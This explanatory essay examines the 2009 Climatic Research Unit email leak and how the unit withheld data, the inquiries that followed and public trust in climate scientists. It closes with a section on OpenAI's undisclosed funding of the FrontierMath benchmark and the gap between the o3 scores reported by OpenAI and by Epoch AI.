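In January 2009 the unit sent part of its station data to a researcher at the Georgia Institute of Technology. McIntyre asked for the data too, and the university refused, citing agreements that barred it from sharing the data with non-academics. He complained on his blog, Climate Audit. The university logged about 60 requests in the five days from 24 July, and ten more by mid-August.

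Most of the requests asked for the confidentiality agreements, and each requester named a few countries. One person forgot to fill in the template and sent it to the university with the instruction to insert "5 or so countries" that nobody had asked about yet still in it. The requests were plainly part of an organised campaign. The unit had about 16 members, most of them students and postdoctoral researchers.

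The unit had told McIntyre that contracts prevented it from releasing the data, so it was reasonable for his readers to ask to see the contracts. But they could have done this with far fewer requests.

On 24 July, Jonathan Jones, a physicist at Oxford, requested the data that the unit had sent to Georgia, rather than the agreements. He was an academic, so a ban on non-academics did not cover him, but the university still refused his request. The Information Commissioner, who enforces both information laws, later examined the university's grounds in detail.

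### The emails about disclosure

On 17 November 2009 an anonymous post on a climate-sceptic blog announced the release of emails, code and documents from the unit. Someone had copied more than 1,000 emails and about 3,000 other documents from a backup server at the university, and the police later concluded that an intruder had broken in over the internet. The emails came from less than 0.3% of the files on the server, and Russell and colleagues presumed that somebody had picked them to support a point of view. They are therefore a poor sample of how the unit usually behaved, but several are quite clear about disclosure.

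In January 2005 Jones wrote that he wouldn't tell anybody about the UK's new Freedom of Information Act. In February he told Mann that if McIntyre and McKitrick ever heard of the Act, "I think I'll delete the file rather than send to anyone". He also said he would "hide behind" data protection law.

In May 2008 David Holland, an electrical engineer, asked the university for Keith Briffa's correspondence about the latest report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Briffa was a tree-ring specialist at the unit. On 29 May Jones asked Mann to delete any emails he had exchanged with Briffa about the report, and said that others would do the same. In December Jones told a colleague that he had "deleted loads of emails" about two months earlier. A week later he mentioned that the university's information officer had told him to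 stop.

Destroying requested information to prevent its release is an offence. The Commissioner's office said in 2010 that the emails were prima facie evidence of one, but that it could not investigate because the six-month limit for a prosecution had passed. Russell and colleagues found a "clear incitement" to delete emails but no evidence that anyone had tried to delete information after a request for it. The dates cast doubt on the second finding, because Holland made his request before Jones wrote to Mann. Nobody settled whether an offence had occurred. Many of the emails that Jones said he had deleted probably survived on the backup server and came out in the leak.

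These emails show that Jones wanted to keep material from people he considered hostile, and that the agreements with weather services were not his only reason for withholding it. They are not evidence that he thought his results were wrong.

### Three inquiries

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee reported first, on 31 March 2010. It had received 58 written submissions but held only one day of hearings, because Parliament was about to dissolve. It concentrated on the accuracy and availability of the unit's data and programs, and on the university's handling of information requests.

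In assessing honesty, the committee considered a 1999 email in which Jones said he had used a "trick" to "hide the decline". The decline was in tree-ring data, not in temperatures. Some tree-ring records match thermometer readings well until about 1960 and then fall below them, for reasons scientists do not fully understand. The committee took "trick" to mean a neat method, noted that the unit had published papers on the mismatch, and found no systematic attempt to mislead.

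The committee said that Jones had followed common practice on openness in climate science and that the practice should change. When a member asked Jones why he had not published all his programs and station lists, he answered that doing so was not standard practice and added, "Maybe it should be". NASA, which produces a similar temperature series, had already put its data and programs online. On the law, the committee put much of the blame on the university, which it said had found ways to support a culture of resisting disclosure to sceptics. It asked for a proper investigation of the possible offence.

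The second inquiry was a panel of scientists led by Lord Oxburgh, a geologist. The university set it up with help from the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, to assess the unit's research. The panel read eleven of the unit's papers, questioned the scientists, and published a report of a few pages on 14 April. It found no scientific misconduct, and the blog Scholars and Rogues (2010) noted that every inquiry completed by then had reached the same verdict. The panel was surprised, however, that researchers who relied so heavily on statistics had not worked more closely with statisticians. It agreed with the unit that those who collect unpublished raw data should decide whether to release them, but it did not rule on whether anyone had broken information law.

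Sir Muir Russell, a former senior civil servant, led the third inquiry, which the university also commissioned. Russell and colleagues reported in July 2010 on the scientists' conduct and offered no opinion on whether their science was right. They concluded that the scientists' rigour and honesty were not in doubt, but found a "consistent pattern of failing to display the proper degree of openness" by both the unit and the university. They also described an ethos of minimal compliance, and at times non-compliance, with the law. The university's information officer may have lacked the standing to challenge senior professors, and senior managers had left him to deal with the matter.

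Russell and colleagues criticized the handling of the "decline" more strongly than the committee did. The email concerned a graph that Jones had supplied for the cover of a 1999 World Meteorological Organization report. The graph left out one tree-ring series after 1960, when it began to disagree with thermometers, and joined tree-ring data to thermometer data. Russell and colleagues did not object to either step in itself, but they called the graph misleading because neither the picture nor the caption disclosed them. Of everything the inquiries examined, this comes closest to manipulation, though none of them found an intent to deceive. It involved tree-ring data, not the station data that the unit had refused to share.

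Critics did not accept the verdicts. Montford argued in *Climategate Inquiries* that all three inquiries were hurried and not independent enough, and that the Royal Society had let the unit suggest papers for the Oxburgh panel to read. The Russell team interviewed the unit's staff but not the people whose requests the unit had refused, although it read about 100 written submissions and published nearly all of them. These are reasonable grounds for discounting the inquiries' conclusions about people's characters, but they matter much less for the part of the Russell team's work that anybody could repeat.

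### Rebuilding the curve from public data

The Russell team tested the most serious allegation, that the unit had stopped others from checking its results, by trying to check those results itself. It downloaded station records from both American archives. It also tested whether it could get readings directly from Japan's weather service, and it could.

The team then calculated three global temperature series, using the same grid as the unit and smoothing the results over five years. The first used the Global Historical Climatology Network's unadjusted records, the second used that archive's adjusted records, and the third used unadjusted records from the National Center for Atmospheric Research. The team used every station with enough data to calculate a normal and made no adjustments of its own. It wrote the program in less than two days and needed no information from the unit.

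All three curves agreed very well with the unit's own. The curves from unadjusted records should have looked different if the unit had invented the warming through its adjustments, and using every usable station in the archive should have shown whether it had picked stations that happened to be warming. The result also agreed with series that NASA and the US National Climatic Data Center had produced by their own methods, and a later re-analysis, Berkeley Earth, supported it.

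A competent sceptic could have tested the Climatic Research Unit's main result, its temperature curve, years earlier without the withheld files, using public data and a few days' work. The unit's refusals to release the files were therefore almost no evidence that the curve was wrong, though they reflected badly on the unit.

Russell and colleagues spelled out the limits of the agreement between the curves. They did not claim that any of the curves was right. The groups used many of the same readings, so if readings around the world had drifted upward as cities grew around the thermometers, all the curves might share the error. The team also did not address the sharp fall in the number of stations after 1991. The Commons committee pointed to satellite series that share no data with the unit's and also show warming, though these begin only in the late 1970s.

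The reconstruction also could not replace an audit of the unit's own calculation. Reproducing CRUTEM3 exactly required the station list, and even with it the Russell team could match only 90% of the stations to the Global Historical Climatology Network. Programs can also contain mistakes too small to change a smoothed global curve. The Met Office, Britain's weather service and the unit's partner on the series, published a program for it in December 2009. John Graham-Cumming, a professional programmer, soon told the committee he had found a bug in the code.

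Narrower claims may depend on records that nobody else has. In a 1990 paper, Jones and others used Chinese stations to estimate how much growing cities affect temperature records, and wrote that these stations had seldom moved. In 2007 a critic, Douglas Keenan, accused Wei-Chyung Wang, who had supplied the Chinese data, of fabricating that statement. The station histories that could have settled the matter no longer seemed to be available, and public archives could not have shown whether the statement was true. Wang's university investigated and rejected the accusation of fraud. In a new analysis published in 2008, Jones found that the stations' exact locations had not affected the conclusion. He later conceded that the stations had probably moved.

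### The two sides' best arguments

The scientists had good reasons to be reluctant to release the data. Some weather services sell their data or restrict their use, and the unit might lose readings it needed every month if it broke its promises to them. Edward Acton, the head of the university, told the committee that seven countries had refused permission to publish and that half had not yet replied. He added that the unit was not a national archive and had no special duty to conserve other people's data. It had few permanent staff, and answering requests took time from research. *Wake the world*, a post on the blog Hot Topic, quotes a submission to the Russell inquiry in which nine prominent climate scientists said that people in their field faced constant accusations of fraud, daily hate mail and demands for every draft and email. The unit's scientists could also argue that the requesters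 did not need its files to test its main result.

The requesters had a strong case too. The public had paid for much of the work, and governments were using it to justify expensive policies. The law gave the requesters a right to the information whether or not Jones liked their motives. Researchers who can choose who checks their work tend to choose friendly people, and McIntyre and McKitrick had already found a flaw in the hockey stick that friendlier readers had missed. The unit had published its list of stations in the 1980s and then stopped. It had given the data to a colleague in Georgia but refused to give them to a critic. Even if other groups had confirmed the global trend, this did not show whether the unit had done its work as its papers described.

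The documents support the scientists on the existence of restrictions and on the campaign, but not on workload as an explanation for the earlier refusals. The university formally logged only seven requests about the unit between January 2007 and June 2009, granting four in full and rejecting three. There were also informal requests, but sending one list of stations would have dealt with the most persistent of them. Russell and colleagues concluded that the unit's unhelpful responses to earlier requests had helped create the conditions for the 2009 campaign.

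The requesters were entitled to more than they got, and all their complaints about the missing list were justified. Some critics also alleged that the unit had prevented anyone from repeating its analysis, but the reconstruction refutes this. McKitrick himself told the inquiry that the issue was mostly the list of additional stations, not whether the data were available.

### The Commissioner's decision

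Jonathan Jones's request formally tested the confidentiality argument. He complained to the Commissioner in December 2009, and the Information Commissioner's Office issued its *Decision Notice* (2011) on 23 June 2011. The disputed files contained monthly temperatures and station details for about 1,750 stations between 30°N and 40°S. The university argued that most of the data were already public, and that releasing the rest would harm international relations, intellectual property and the weather services that had supplied the data.

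It said that the Global Historical Climatology Network had the same data for 85.5% of the stations, different data for another 11.8%, and nothing for 2.7%. In 2009 the university had told the press that more than 95% of the unit's raw station data had been accessible there for years. That figure covered the whole collection, so the two statements need not conflict, but "accessible" overstated how easy the data were to obtain. When the Commissioner asked how Jonathan Jones could have found the matching records, the university described a four-stage procedure with a separate computer program for each stage. The Commissioner ruled that this was not easy access, and noted that the university had never told Jones which stations to look for.

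The university's most substantial argument was about international relations. It said that many weather services supplied data on condition that nobody passed them on, and that a service whose data leaked might cut off all British researchers. It cited a dispute from the early 2000s, when an American data centre blocked access to some European data for a couple of years to satisfy the French and other weather services. As an example of the terms, it produced a Met Office licence that forbade passing data to third parties "under any circumstances". A licence with that wording would also have ruled out sending the data to Georgia. Other agreements were verbal and at least ten years old, and the university had no written record of them.

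In December 2009 the Met Office wrote to weather services around the world on the unit's behalf, asking permission to publish their data. The replies covered the disputed stations as follows.

| Weather service's response | Stations | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreed without conditions | 144 | 8.2% |
| Agreed with conditions, usually minor | 424 | 24.2% |
| Agreed for most of its stations | 51 | 2.9% |
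| No reply, or no final decision | 1,063 | 60.8% |
| Refused | 2 | 0.1% |
| Not contacted | 65 | 3.7% |

The case depended partly on how to interpret the lack of a reply from some services. The unit treated it as a refusal unless the data were already in the public archive. The Commissioner was willing to assume that some of these services objected, but an objection did not prove that they would retaliate. By law, the university had to show that harm was more likely than not. Its account was plausible, but only Trinidad and Tobago's service had refused outright for stations in the disputed files, and it had given no reason.

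The other two arguments failed in much the same way. The Commissioner accepted that the university and the weather services probably owned rights in the data, but the university had not shown that releasing it would harm anyone. The files were already months old when Jonathan Jones asked for them, they covered only part of the world, and most of their contents were available free elsewhere. The university also argued that weather services might lose income or private suppliers, but it had almost no evidence from the services to support this.

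The Information Commissioner's Office decided that the university had not proved enough about the agreements to justify withholding the data. It did not find that the agreements were a pretext. Written records of what the unit had promised, and to whom, might have changed the decision. They would also have given McIntyre's readers a way to check the unit's account in 2009.

The Commissioner gave the university 35 days to release the files. The unit was already changing its practice. In January, Carbon Brief's *Time to move on* (2011) reported that the university was hiring staff to put more than 20 years of its data in one public place. On 27 July the university went beyond the order and released nearly all the station data that were not yet public, including those from Trinidad and Tobago. It held back only the data from Poland, which lay outside the area of the request and had refused to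 release them. The university complained that publishing data against a supplier's explicit wishes could damage British research collaborations abroad.

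## Trust in climate scientists after the 2009 leak

By July 2011, when the University of East Anglia released most of its remaining station data, three inquiries had found no fabrication by its scientists, but trust in climate scientists had fallen in the United States. Most people who blamed the leaked emails for their loss of trust were conservatives. Survey results conflict on whether the decline lasted.

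### How far trust fell, and among whom

*Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust* (Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues, 2012) compared two surveys of American adults from the same online panel. The first covered 2,164 people in October and November 2008. The second covered 1,001 people and began on December 24, 2009, about five weeks after the leak. The share who strongly or somewhat trusted scientists as a source of information about global warming fell by nine percentage points, to 74%. Scientists still ranked well above television weather reporters (56%), President Obama (51%) and the mainstream news media (36%).

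In the second survey, 29% of people said they had heard of the emails, and some of those had not followed the story at all. About a quarter of the sample, fewer than 300 people, therefore answered questions about the story's effect. Of these, 53% said it had given them less trust in climate scientists, 43% said it had made no difference and 5% said it had given them more. Overall, about one in eight American adults reported losing trust because of the emails.

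Loss of trust depended heavily on politics. Among those who had followed the story, 80% of conservatives reported less trust, compared with 9% of liberals. A strongly individualistic outlook, which tends to go with opposition to government action on climate, predicted the loss of trust better than conservatism did.

Among people who had followed the story, 69% agreed that the scientists had changed their results to make global warming appear worse, and 66% agreed that they had conspired to suppress research they disagreed with. The survey took place almost three months before the first inquiry reported, so it cannot show whether the inquiry's findings would have changed these people's minds.

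One adult in eight could account for a nine-point fall only if about 70% of them moved from trusting scientists to distrusting them. Some probably distrusted scientists on this subject already, and others may have lost some trust without coming to distrust them. People are also unreliable judges of what changed their minds. For example, someone who already disliked climate policy may have used the emails to justify an old opinion.

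*Climategate Undermined Belief in Global Warming Among Many American TV Meteorologists* (Maibach, Witte and Wilson) found that weathercasters who had followed the story rated their trust in climate scientists at 2.8 on average, compared with 3.2 for those who had not. Political ideology predicted a negative reaction to the story, but professional certification did not.

### How long it lasted

William Anderegg and Gregory Goldsmith used Google searches to measure how quickly public attention to the leak faded. Kelly (2014) reports in *Public interest in climate change unshaken by scandal, but unstirred by science* that searches for "climategate" halved every six days and fell to a tenth of their peak after 22 days. People searched for "global warming hoax" more in the year before the leak than in the year after. Anderegg said many scientists believed the affair had permanently damaged public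 trust, which he called "just not true".

His conclusion is stronger than search data can support. Someone who has decided that scientists are dishonest has no reason to keep searching, and someone who types "hoax" may be looking for a rebuttal. According to Hope (2014) in *What Google searches can (and can't) reveal about climate skepticism*, Goldsmith himself urged caution about inferring motives from searches. The paper also acknowledges that its data give no insight into whether opinions changed. Interest lasted much longer among committed sceptics. DeSmog's *Climate Deniers Still Tout Debunked Conspiracy 5 Years On* (2014) describes a study which found that sceptic blogs wrote about the emails more and more as other people forgot them.

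Opinion polls are better evidence, though few ask about trust. In May 2011, a year and a half after the leak, 76% of Americans trusted scientists as a source on global warming, according to Leiserowitz and colleagues. That was close to the 74% measured just after the leak and still below the 2008 level. Belief that warming was happening had recovered about half of its loss.

Another survey series suggests that the leak did little lasting damage to trust. Stanford's Political Psychology Research Group's *Trust in Scientists* puts the share of Americans with at least moderate trust in scientists' statements about the environment at 72% in 2006 and 74% in 2020. The group concludes that trust did not waver after 2009, but comparing those two years would not reveal a fall and recovery in between. The group's June 2010 survey is more useful. About a third of Americans remembered hearing of the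 emails, 71% of those could not recall any details, and only 9% of Americans said the affair showed that climate scientists should not be trusted.

The same series later fell from 75% in 2020 to 67% in 2024, according to Resources for the Future's *American Understanding of Climate Change* (2024). (Stanford's own figure for 2020 is one point lower.) The emails are unlikely to have caused a decline that began more than a decade after they were leaked.

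| Measure | Before the leak | Soon after | Later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trust scientists as a source on global warming (Leiserowitz and colleagues) | 83% (2008) | 74% (winter 2009–10) | 76% (2011) |
| Trust what scientists say about the environment at least moderately (Stanford; Resources for the Future for 2024) | 72% (2006) | | 74% (2020), 67% (2024) |
| Say global warming is happening (Leiserowitz and colleagues) | 71% (2008) | 57% (winter 2009–10) | 64% (2011) |

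Pollsters have tracked beliefs about the climate more regularly than trust in climate scientists. Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* reports that the share of Americans who attribute warming mainly to human activity was at its lowest, 50%, in 2010 and stood at 64% in March 2026. The gap between the parties on this question grew from 20 percentage points in 2001 (72% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans) to 62 points in 2026 (90% and 28%). Trust is also divided by party. Live Science's *Science of Disbelief* reports a Pew survey in which 55% of liberal Democrats called climate scientists trustworthy, compared with 15% of conservative Republicans. The leak may have hardened that division, but party views had been moving apart for years before it.

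### Why nobody can isolate the effect of withheld data

Much besides the leak changed between the two surveys that Leiserowitz and colleagues compared. Unemployment rose from 6.6% to about 10%, and people worried about their jobs may have worried less about the climate. Newspaper coverage of global warming had fallen to about a third of its 2007 peak before a brief surge around the Copenhagen climate summit. A Democratic president had taken office and the House of Representatives had passed a climate bill, which made the subject more partisan. The second survey also followed an unusually cold and snowy December. The weather cannot be the whole explanation, however, because Gallup had found public concern falling as early as spring 2009, which was also months before the emails appeared.

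Evidence is mixed on whether the recession contributed to the decline in belief. *Climate Insights 2020* (Krosnick and MacInnis, 2020) describes an analysis of surveys from 2008 to early 2010 in which unemployed Americans were no less likely than employed ones to believe in global warming. But belief fell further in states where unemployment rose more. Hulme (2013) notes in *Exploring climate change through science and in society* that trust in many British public institutions was falling at the same time, and doubts that the emails alone can explain the British polls.

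Even a perfect measure of the leak's effect would not isolate the effect of withholding data. Most people learned of the refusals from the same news stories that covered the "trick", the requests to delete emails and the scientists' contempt for their critics. Within weeks they also heard that a United Nations climate report had greatly exaggerated how fast Himalayan glaciers would melt. The survey questions covered whether scientists had changed results or suppressed research, but not whether people minded that the unit had withheld its station data.

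The unit had been refusing requests for years before the leak, and there is little sign that anyone outside a small group of requesters and blog readers noticed. A refusal therefore probably matters little to the general public until it becomes news. The refusals mattered a great deal to the requesters, who were also the people most likely to check the work.

### Berkeley Earth

Richard Muller, a physicist at the University of California, Berkeley, was an unusually well-qualified doubter. He had criticised the hockey stick graph in print, and after the leak he told an audience that he would no longer read papers by some of the scientists involved. In 2010 he and his daughter Elizabeth set up Berkeley Earth to recalculate the world's land temperatures. Some climate scientists questioned his reputation as a sceptic, because he had long accepted that carbon dioxide would warm the planet. He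 mainly doubted that the existing temperature records were reliable.

Sceptics had reason to listen to Muller. In testimony to Congress, he praised the work of McIntyre and of Anthony Watts, a blogger who had organised volunteers to inspect American weather stations, as "true science, conducted with integrity and high standards". A reader quoted the testimony in the comments on *CRU Refuses FOI Request for Yamal Climategate Chronology*, a post on McIntyre's blog, Climate Audit. Muller's funders were also hard to dismiss as friends of the climate establishment. The largest private gift, $150,000, came from a foundation run by Charles Koch, an oil and chemicals billionaire whose money had also supported groups opposed to climate policy. Other money came from a fund set up by Bill Gates and from the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a government research centre.

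Berkeley Earth combined records from more than a dozen archives, covering over 36,000 stations. The Climatic Research Unit had used about 4,000, partly because its method required each station to have enough readings from 1961 to 1990. Berkeley Earth's program estimated every station's baseline together with the regional temperature, so it could also use records that were short or came from other periods.

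Berkeley Earth also treated breaks in a record differently. Suppose a station moved uphill in 1962 and its readings dropped by two degrees. Other groups would estimate the drop and shift one part of the record to match the other. Critics suspected that such adjustments created warming. Berkeley Earth would split the record at 1962 and treat the pieces as two stations, each with its own baseline. Its program then gave less weight to records that differed from those of nearby stations.

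*A New Estimate of the Average Earth Surface Land Temperature Spanning 1753 to 2011* (Rohde, Muller and colleagues, 2013) found that land warmed by 0.90 ± 0.05°C between the 1950s and the 2000s. The curve closely matched the existing series after 1880, and an earlier draft put the warming towards the high end of the range of those series. The team also compared all its stations with about 16,000 sites far from any built-up area and found no sign that growing cities had exaggerated the global trend, a possibility that the Russell inquiry's quick reconstruction could not rule out. Stations that Watts's volunteers had rated as poor showed about as much warming as better ones.

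The project published its data and programs. Muller announced the first results in October 2011, and in 2012 he called himself a converted sceptic and said that humans were almost entirely responsible for the warming. He found that the unit's curve was right, although he had stopped trusting some of its scientists.

Other doubters did not follow Muller. Watts had promised before the results came out to accept whatever the project found, but he then objected that Muller had publicised the papers before peer review and had tested station quality over 60 years, when the ratings were suitable only for the last 30. Ross McKitrick, who had refereed the paper on cities for a journal, published his reviews and argued that the paper's method could not detect the effect it was meant to measure. The papers eventually appeared in a new journal with no reputation. Judith Curry, a climatologist on the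 team, accepted the temperature work but declined to co-author the paper attributing the warming to carbon dioxide, because she found that argument far too simple. Her objection was reasonable, since measuring a rise in temperature does not establish its cause.

Most climate scientists were already convinced and learned little from the project. No good survey seems to have tested whether it changed minds among the public. It most clearly persuaded Muller, who had done the work himself. For everyone else, its value lies mainly in the evidence that a group with different methods, different funders and a skeptical leader found no serious fault in the curve.

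### Refusals after the inquiries

While Berkeley Earth was preparing its first results, the University of East Anglia was in another dispute with McIntyre. A leaked email from 2006 mentioned a temperature history that the unit had built by combining tree-ring series from the Yamal peninsula and the Ural mountains in northern Russia. McIntyre suspected that the unit had left the combined series out of a 2008 paper because of what it showed, and he complained that the inquiries had never examined it. Early in 2011 he requested the series and a list of the sites in it.

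The university refused both requests. It said that the work was unfinished and that choosing the sites was a creative act protected by intellectual property law. It also argued that releasing the material would make a leading journal less likely to publish the results, which would cost the university research funding. McIntyre found this a strange argument from scientists who said the future of the planet was at stake. A commenter on his blog defended the refusal. He pointed out that the underlying measurements were already online, so McIntyre could build his own series, and argued that nobody should have to give a rival an unpublished analysis. This is a better case for withholding than the unit had for its station list, although a list of sites would reveal much less than the series itself.

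On appeal, the university dropped some of its reasons for refusal but kept its intellectual property claim. McIntyre replied on 23 July 2011, four days before the university released its station data. In Climate Audit's *"Building Trust" and FOI Refusals*, he wrote that he no longer trusted anything from the unit, but added, "That doesn't mean that I assume that it's 'wrong'". In other words, he would no longer accept the unit's claims without seeing the evidence.

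Curry had argued that scientists could rebuild trust by communicating better, especially about uncertainty. McIntyre thought this missed the point. He asked what the unit hoped to gain from winning such a fight, and how it expected to earn trust while refusing to show its data. He also borrowed the communication scholar Jean Goodwin's comparison of climate scientists to a used-car dealer who wins over suspicious buyers by offering an extended guarantee. Opening the files would be a similar guarantee, because scientists who do so stand to lose if their work is bad.

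McIntyre was not a typical member of the public, and no one can know whether full disclosure would have satisfied him. His criticism is still persuasive, because each new refusal gave people already watching the unit another reason to doubt that its habits had changed.

### Whether trust should depend on openness

Some philosophers doubt that disclosure is the right remedy. Stephen John (2018), in *Epistemic Trust and the Ethics of Science Communication*, uses the leak to argue that transparency can make people less likely to believe claims they should believe.

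He starts from the fact that most people cannot check scientific claims themselves. They can still learn from scientists if they trust that scientific institutions generally accept only claims that meet the field's standards, and that such claims are worth believing. He adds that many people have a false picture of how good science works. They may expect scientists to be detached, follow a fixed method and never use judgement about awkward data. When transparency shows them real scientists being rude about rivals and using "tricks" to draw graphs, they conclude that the institutions have failed and reject claims that in fact met the standards. In that case, openness has reduced justified trust, even if nobody did anything wrong.

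A large share of people thought the emails proved falsification, which fits this account, but the political split fits it less well. Liberals presumably have a false picture of science about as often as conservatives do, yet few of them lost trust. People's existing views on climate policy seem to have mattered more than their views on scientific method. The leak was also a poor test of ordinary openness, because someone had apparently selected the emails to do damage. John's argument applies much better to private correspondence than to a file of monthly temperatures, which has no tone to misread.

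Onora O'Neill makes a different case in her 2002 Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*. She argues that more trust is not always better, because trusting a liar is a mistake. People should trust those who are trustworthy, and for that they need evidence they can assess. Publishing more material does not help those who lack the time or skill to judge it. It may even make the material worse, since people who know that strangers will read their records have a reason to write blandly or evasively. O'Neill concludes that deception damages trust more than secrecy does, and that an organisation can disclose a great deal and still deceive people.

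She also warned against relying on polls, because people who tell a pollster that they distrust a profession often keep using its services. None of the surveys of trust in climate scientists measured whether people acted differently after the leak.

The premise about public ability is correct for the unit's data, since few people could do anything with 4,000 station records. But a competent outsider can check the records and report what they show, as Berkeley Earth did, provided the outsider has access to them. The public then only has to judge whether that outsider is competent and independent, which is easier. O'Neill favoured accountability to independent people with enough time and experience to assess the work, so her argument is more against dumping documents on the public than against letting experts see them.

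John's argument also depends on outside checking. People who cannot judge a claim rely on scientific institutions to stop bad ones, and those institutions can stop only the errors that someone is able to find. The flaw in the hockey stick, for example, became known only after McIntyre and McKitrick obtained the data.

One compromise would be to give only qualified experts access to the raw material. This would address John's worry about readers with a false picture of science, and it would protect scientists from some of the hostile requests they complained about. But someone has to decide who is qualified, and the people making the claims should not be the ones to decide. The University of East Anglia made that decision itself when it shared station data with a researcher in Georgia but not with McIntyre.

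## FrontierMath: a benchmark funded by a company it tested

Access was also unequal in a dispute over FrontierMath, a mathematics test for AI systems. This time OpenAI, one of the companies whose models the test measures, had greater access. It had paid for the problems and could see most of the answers, and the public learned of this late. Nobody has shown that OpenAI misused its access, so the case comes close to isolating how unequal access and late disclosure affect confidence.

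Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, introduced FrontierMath in November 2024. More than 70 mathematicians worked on it, according to *Thinking Machines* (2025), a paper on mathematical reasoning in language models. Its problems range from advanced undergraduate work to early-career research, as Epoch AI explains in *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, and each has a short final answer that a program can check. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours. The leading models at the time solved less than 2% of the problems.

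### Why it matters who has seen the questions

Short answers are easy to mark but also easy to memorize. Suppose a model can solve 10 of 100 problems and has memorized the answers to 20 others. It scores 30%, the same as a model that can solve 30. On new problems of the same difficulty, the first model would score about 10% and the second about 30%.

A developer can also benefit without training on the questions, by testing many versions of a model on them and keeping the one that scores best. Suppose ten versions are equally good and would each solve 20 problems out of 100 on average. Their scores would vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about four points, so the best of the ten would typically score about 26%. That version would still average only 20% on new questions.

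Developers can gain this kind of advantage even on a test with no secret answers. Chatbot Arena ranks models by users' votes between two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that the site had let a few large companies test many unreleased versions privately and publish only the best result. The paper counted 27 versions from Meta before it released Llama 4. LMArena, which operates the site, replied that the paper contained errors, that the site's policy on private testing was public and that any developer could submit models.

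### Who paid, and who knew

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* gives the fullest account of the arrangement. OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had the questions and solutions, except for a held-out set that Epoch was still preparing. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

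Epoch also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement publicly. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, but got it only shortly before OpenAI announced its new model, o3, on 20 December. About seven hours before the o3 announcement, Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support, but did not mention that OpenAI owned the problems or could see the solutions.

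OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath came out in January 2025, after a contractor on the project complained in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Epoch had made contributors sign confidentiality agreements and told them not to discuss the problems by email. The contractor believed that most contributors expected only Epoch to have the answers.

Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologized in a reply to the post. He said the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing who the funder was and what data it could see. Epoch had told some of the mathematicians, but not all, that an AI lab was paying, and it had not named the lab. Epoch later said that the contract had never prevented it from telling contributors that the sponsor was an AI company, so the contract explains why Epoch did not name OpenAI but not why many contributors did not know that an AI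 company was involved.

Besiroglu also said OpenAI had made a "verbal agreement" not to train on the problems. He described a held-out set as an extra safeguard, which gave the impression that it already existed, but Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said Epoch was still developing it. When OpenAI announced o3's score, the public therefore had only OpenAI's private, unwritten assurance that it had kept the answers out of training.

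Several people on LessWrong urged Epoch to get the promise in writing. One of the mathematicians doubted that this would help much, because nobody could check whether OpenAI had complied, and developers often train on data without noticing. Another commenter thought a written promise would at least expose OpenAI to more legal risk if a whistleblower later revealed a breach. A promise not to train on the problems would also have left OpenAI free to use them to choose between versions of a model. Nat McAleese of OpenAI also denied this use, saying the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide o3's development "at all".

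### Two scores for o3

OpenAI announced that o3 had solved 25.2% of the problems, compared with 2.0% for the best earlier model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. OpenAI had run the test itself. Glazer said he personally believed the score, but that Epoch could not vouch for it until it had done its own evaluation.

OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, and on 18 April Epoch reported that the released model had scored about 10%. In *OpenAI's o3*, Crouse (2025) took the discrepancy as a reason to scrutinise AI benchmarks more closely. The drop was consistent with the model having memorized answers, but also with several innocent explanations, and Epoch had not tested for memorization by comparing the same model on old and new questions.

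One explanation is that the models were different. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs another benchmark and had tested o3 before its release, said the public version was not the model it had tested. The December version apparently also used more computing power.

With more computing power, a reasoning model can work on a problem for longer, try several approaches and check its answers. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, in which Epoch AI documents its methods, suggests that OpenAI may have used more computing power during the test, or a better scaffold (the software that lets a model run code and manage its work). OpenAI's December results also included a lower figure that matched Epoch's 10%. In November 2025, Epoch raised its limit on the text a model could process per problem tenfold, because more and more models were exceeding the old one.

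Similarly, a member of Epoch's staff reported in *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a LessWrong discussion, that the smaller model o3-mini scored 11% in Epoch's test, well below OpenAI's result. He had read the model's reasoning from the higher-scoring run. It was extremely long, and the model often caught its own mistakes and started again. This is some evidence against memorization, but only for o3-mini, since a model that has memorized an answer does not need to search for it.

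The two tests also used different problems. OpenAI used an early set of 180, and Epoch used 290. The difference in problems probably can't explain the whole gap. A score of 10% on 290 problems means about 29 correct answers. Even if all 29 were among the original 180, o3 would have scored only 16% on that set. If it had also solved ten problems that Epoch later made public and left out of its own test, it would have scored 22%.

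OpenAI's December figure remained unusually high for some time. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) quotes Epoch's measurements, in which no model had reached 25% by September 2025 and GPT-5 came closest at 24.83%. More computing power could also explain why OpenAI's figure was higher.

Nobody has produced evidence that OpenAI trained o3 on FrontierMath or used the problems to tune it. But Epoch does not appear to have published a held-out score for the December version, so nobody outside OpenAI has ruled this out. The 10% result showed that the released model fell short of the advertised performance under Epoch's conditions, not that OpenAI had trained or tuned o3 on the benchmark.

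### What people stopped trusting

Some readers lost trust in Epoch without losing much confidence in the score. One commenter on LessWrong thought that o3's results were probably uncontaminated, and did not mind OpenAI's funding or its access to the solutions. But he objected to Epoch concealing both, and predicted that people would not trust Epoch in future. Others were much more suspicious of OpenAI, and one called hiding the arrangement "very similar to lying to the public".

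Commenters who worried about the dangers of advanced AI were angry that mathematicians had unknowingly helped a company improve its models. That complaint had little to do with whether the score was right, so no later test could resolve it. The commenters were a small group who followed AI closely, and their reactions don't show what most people thought.

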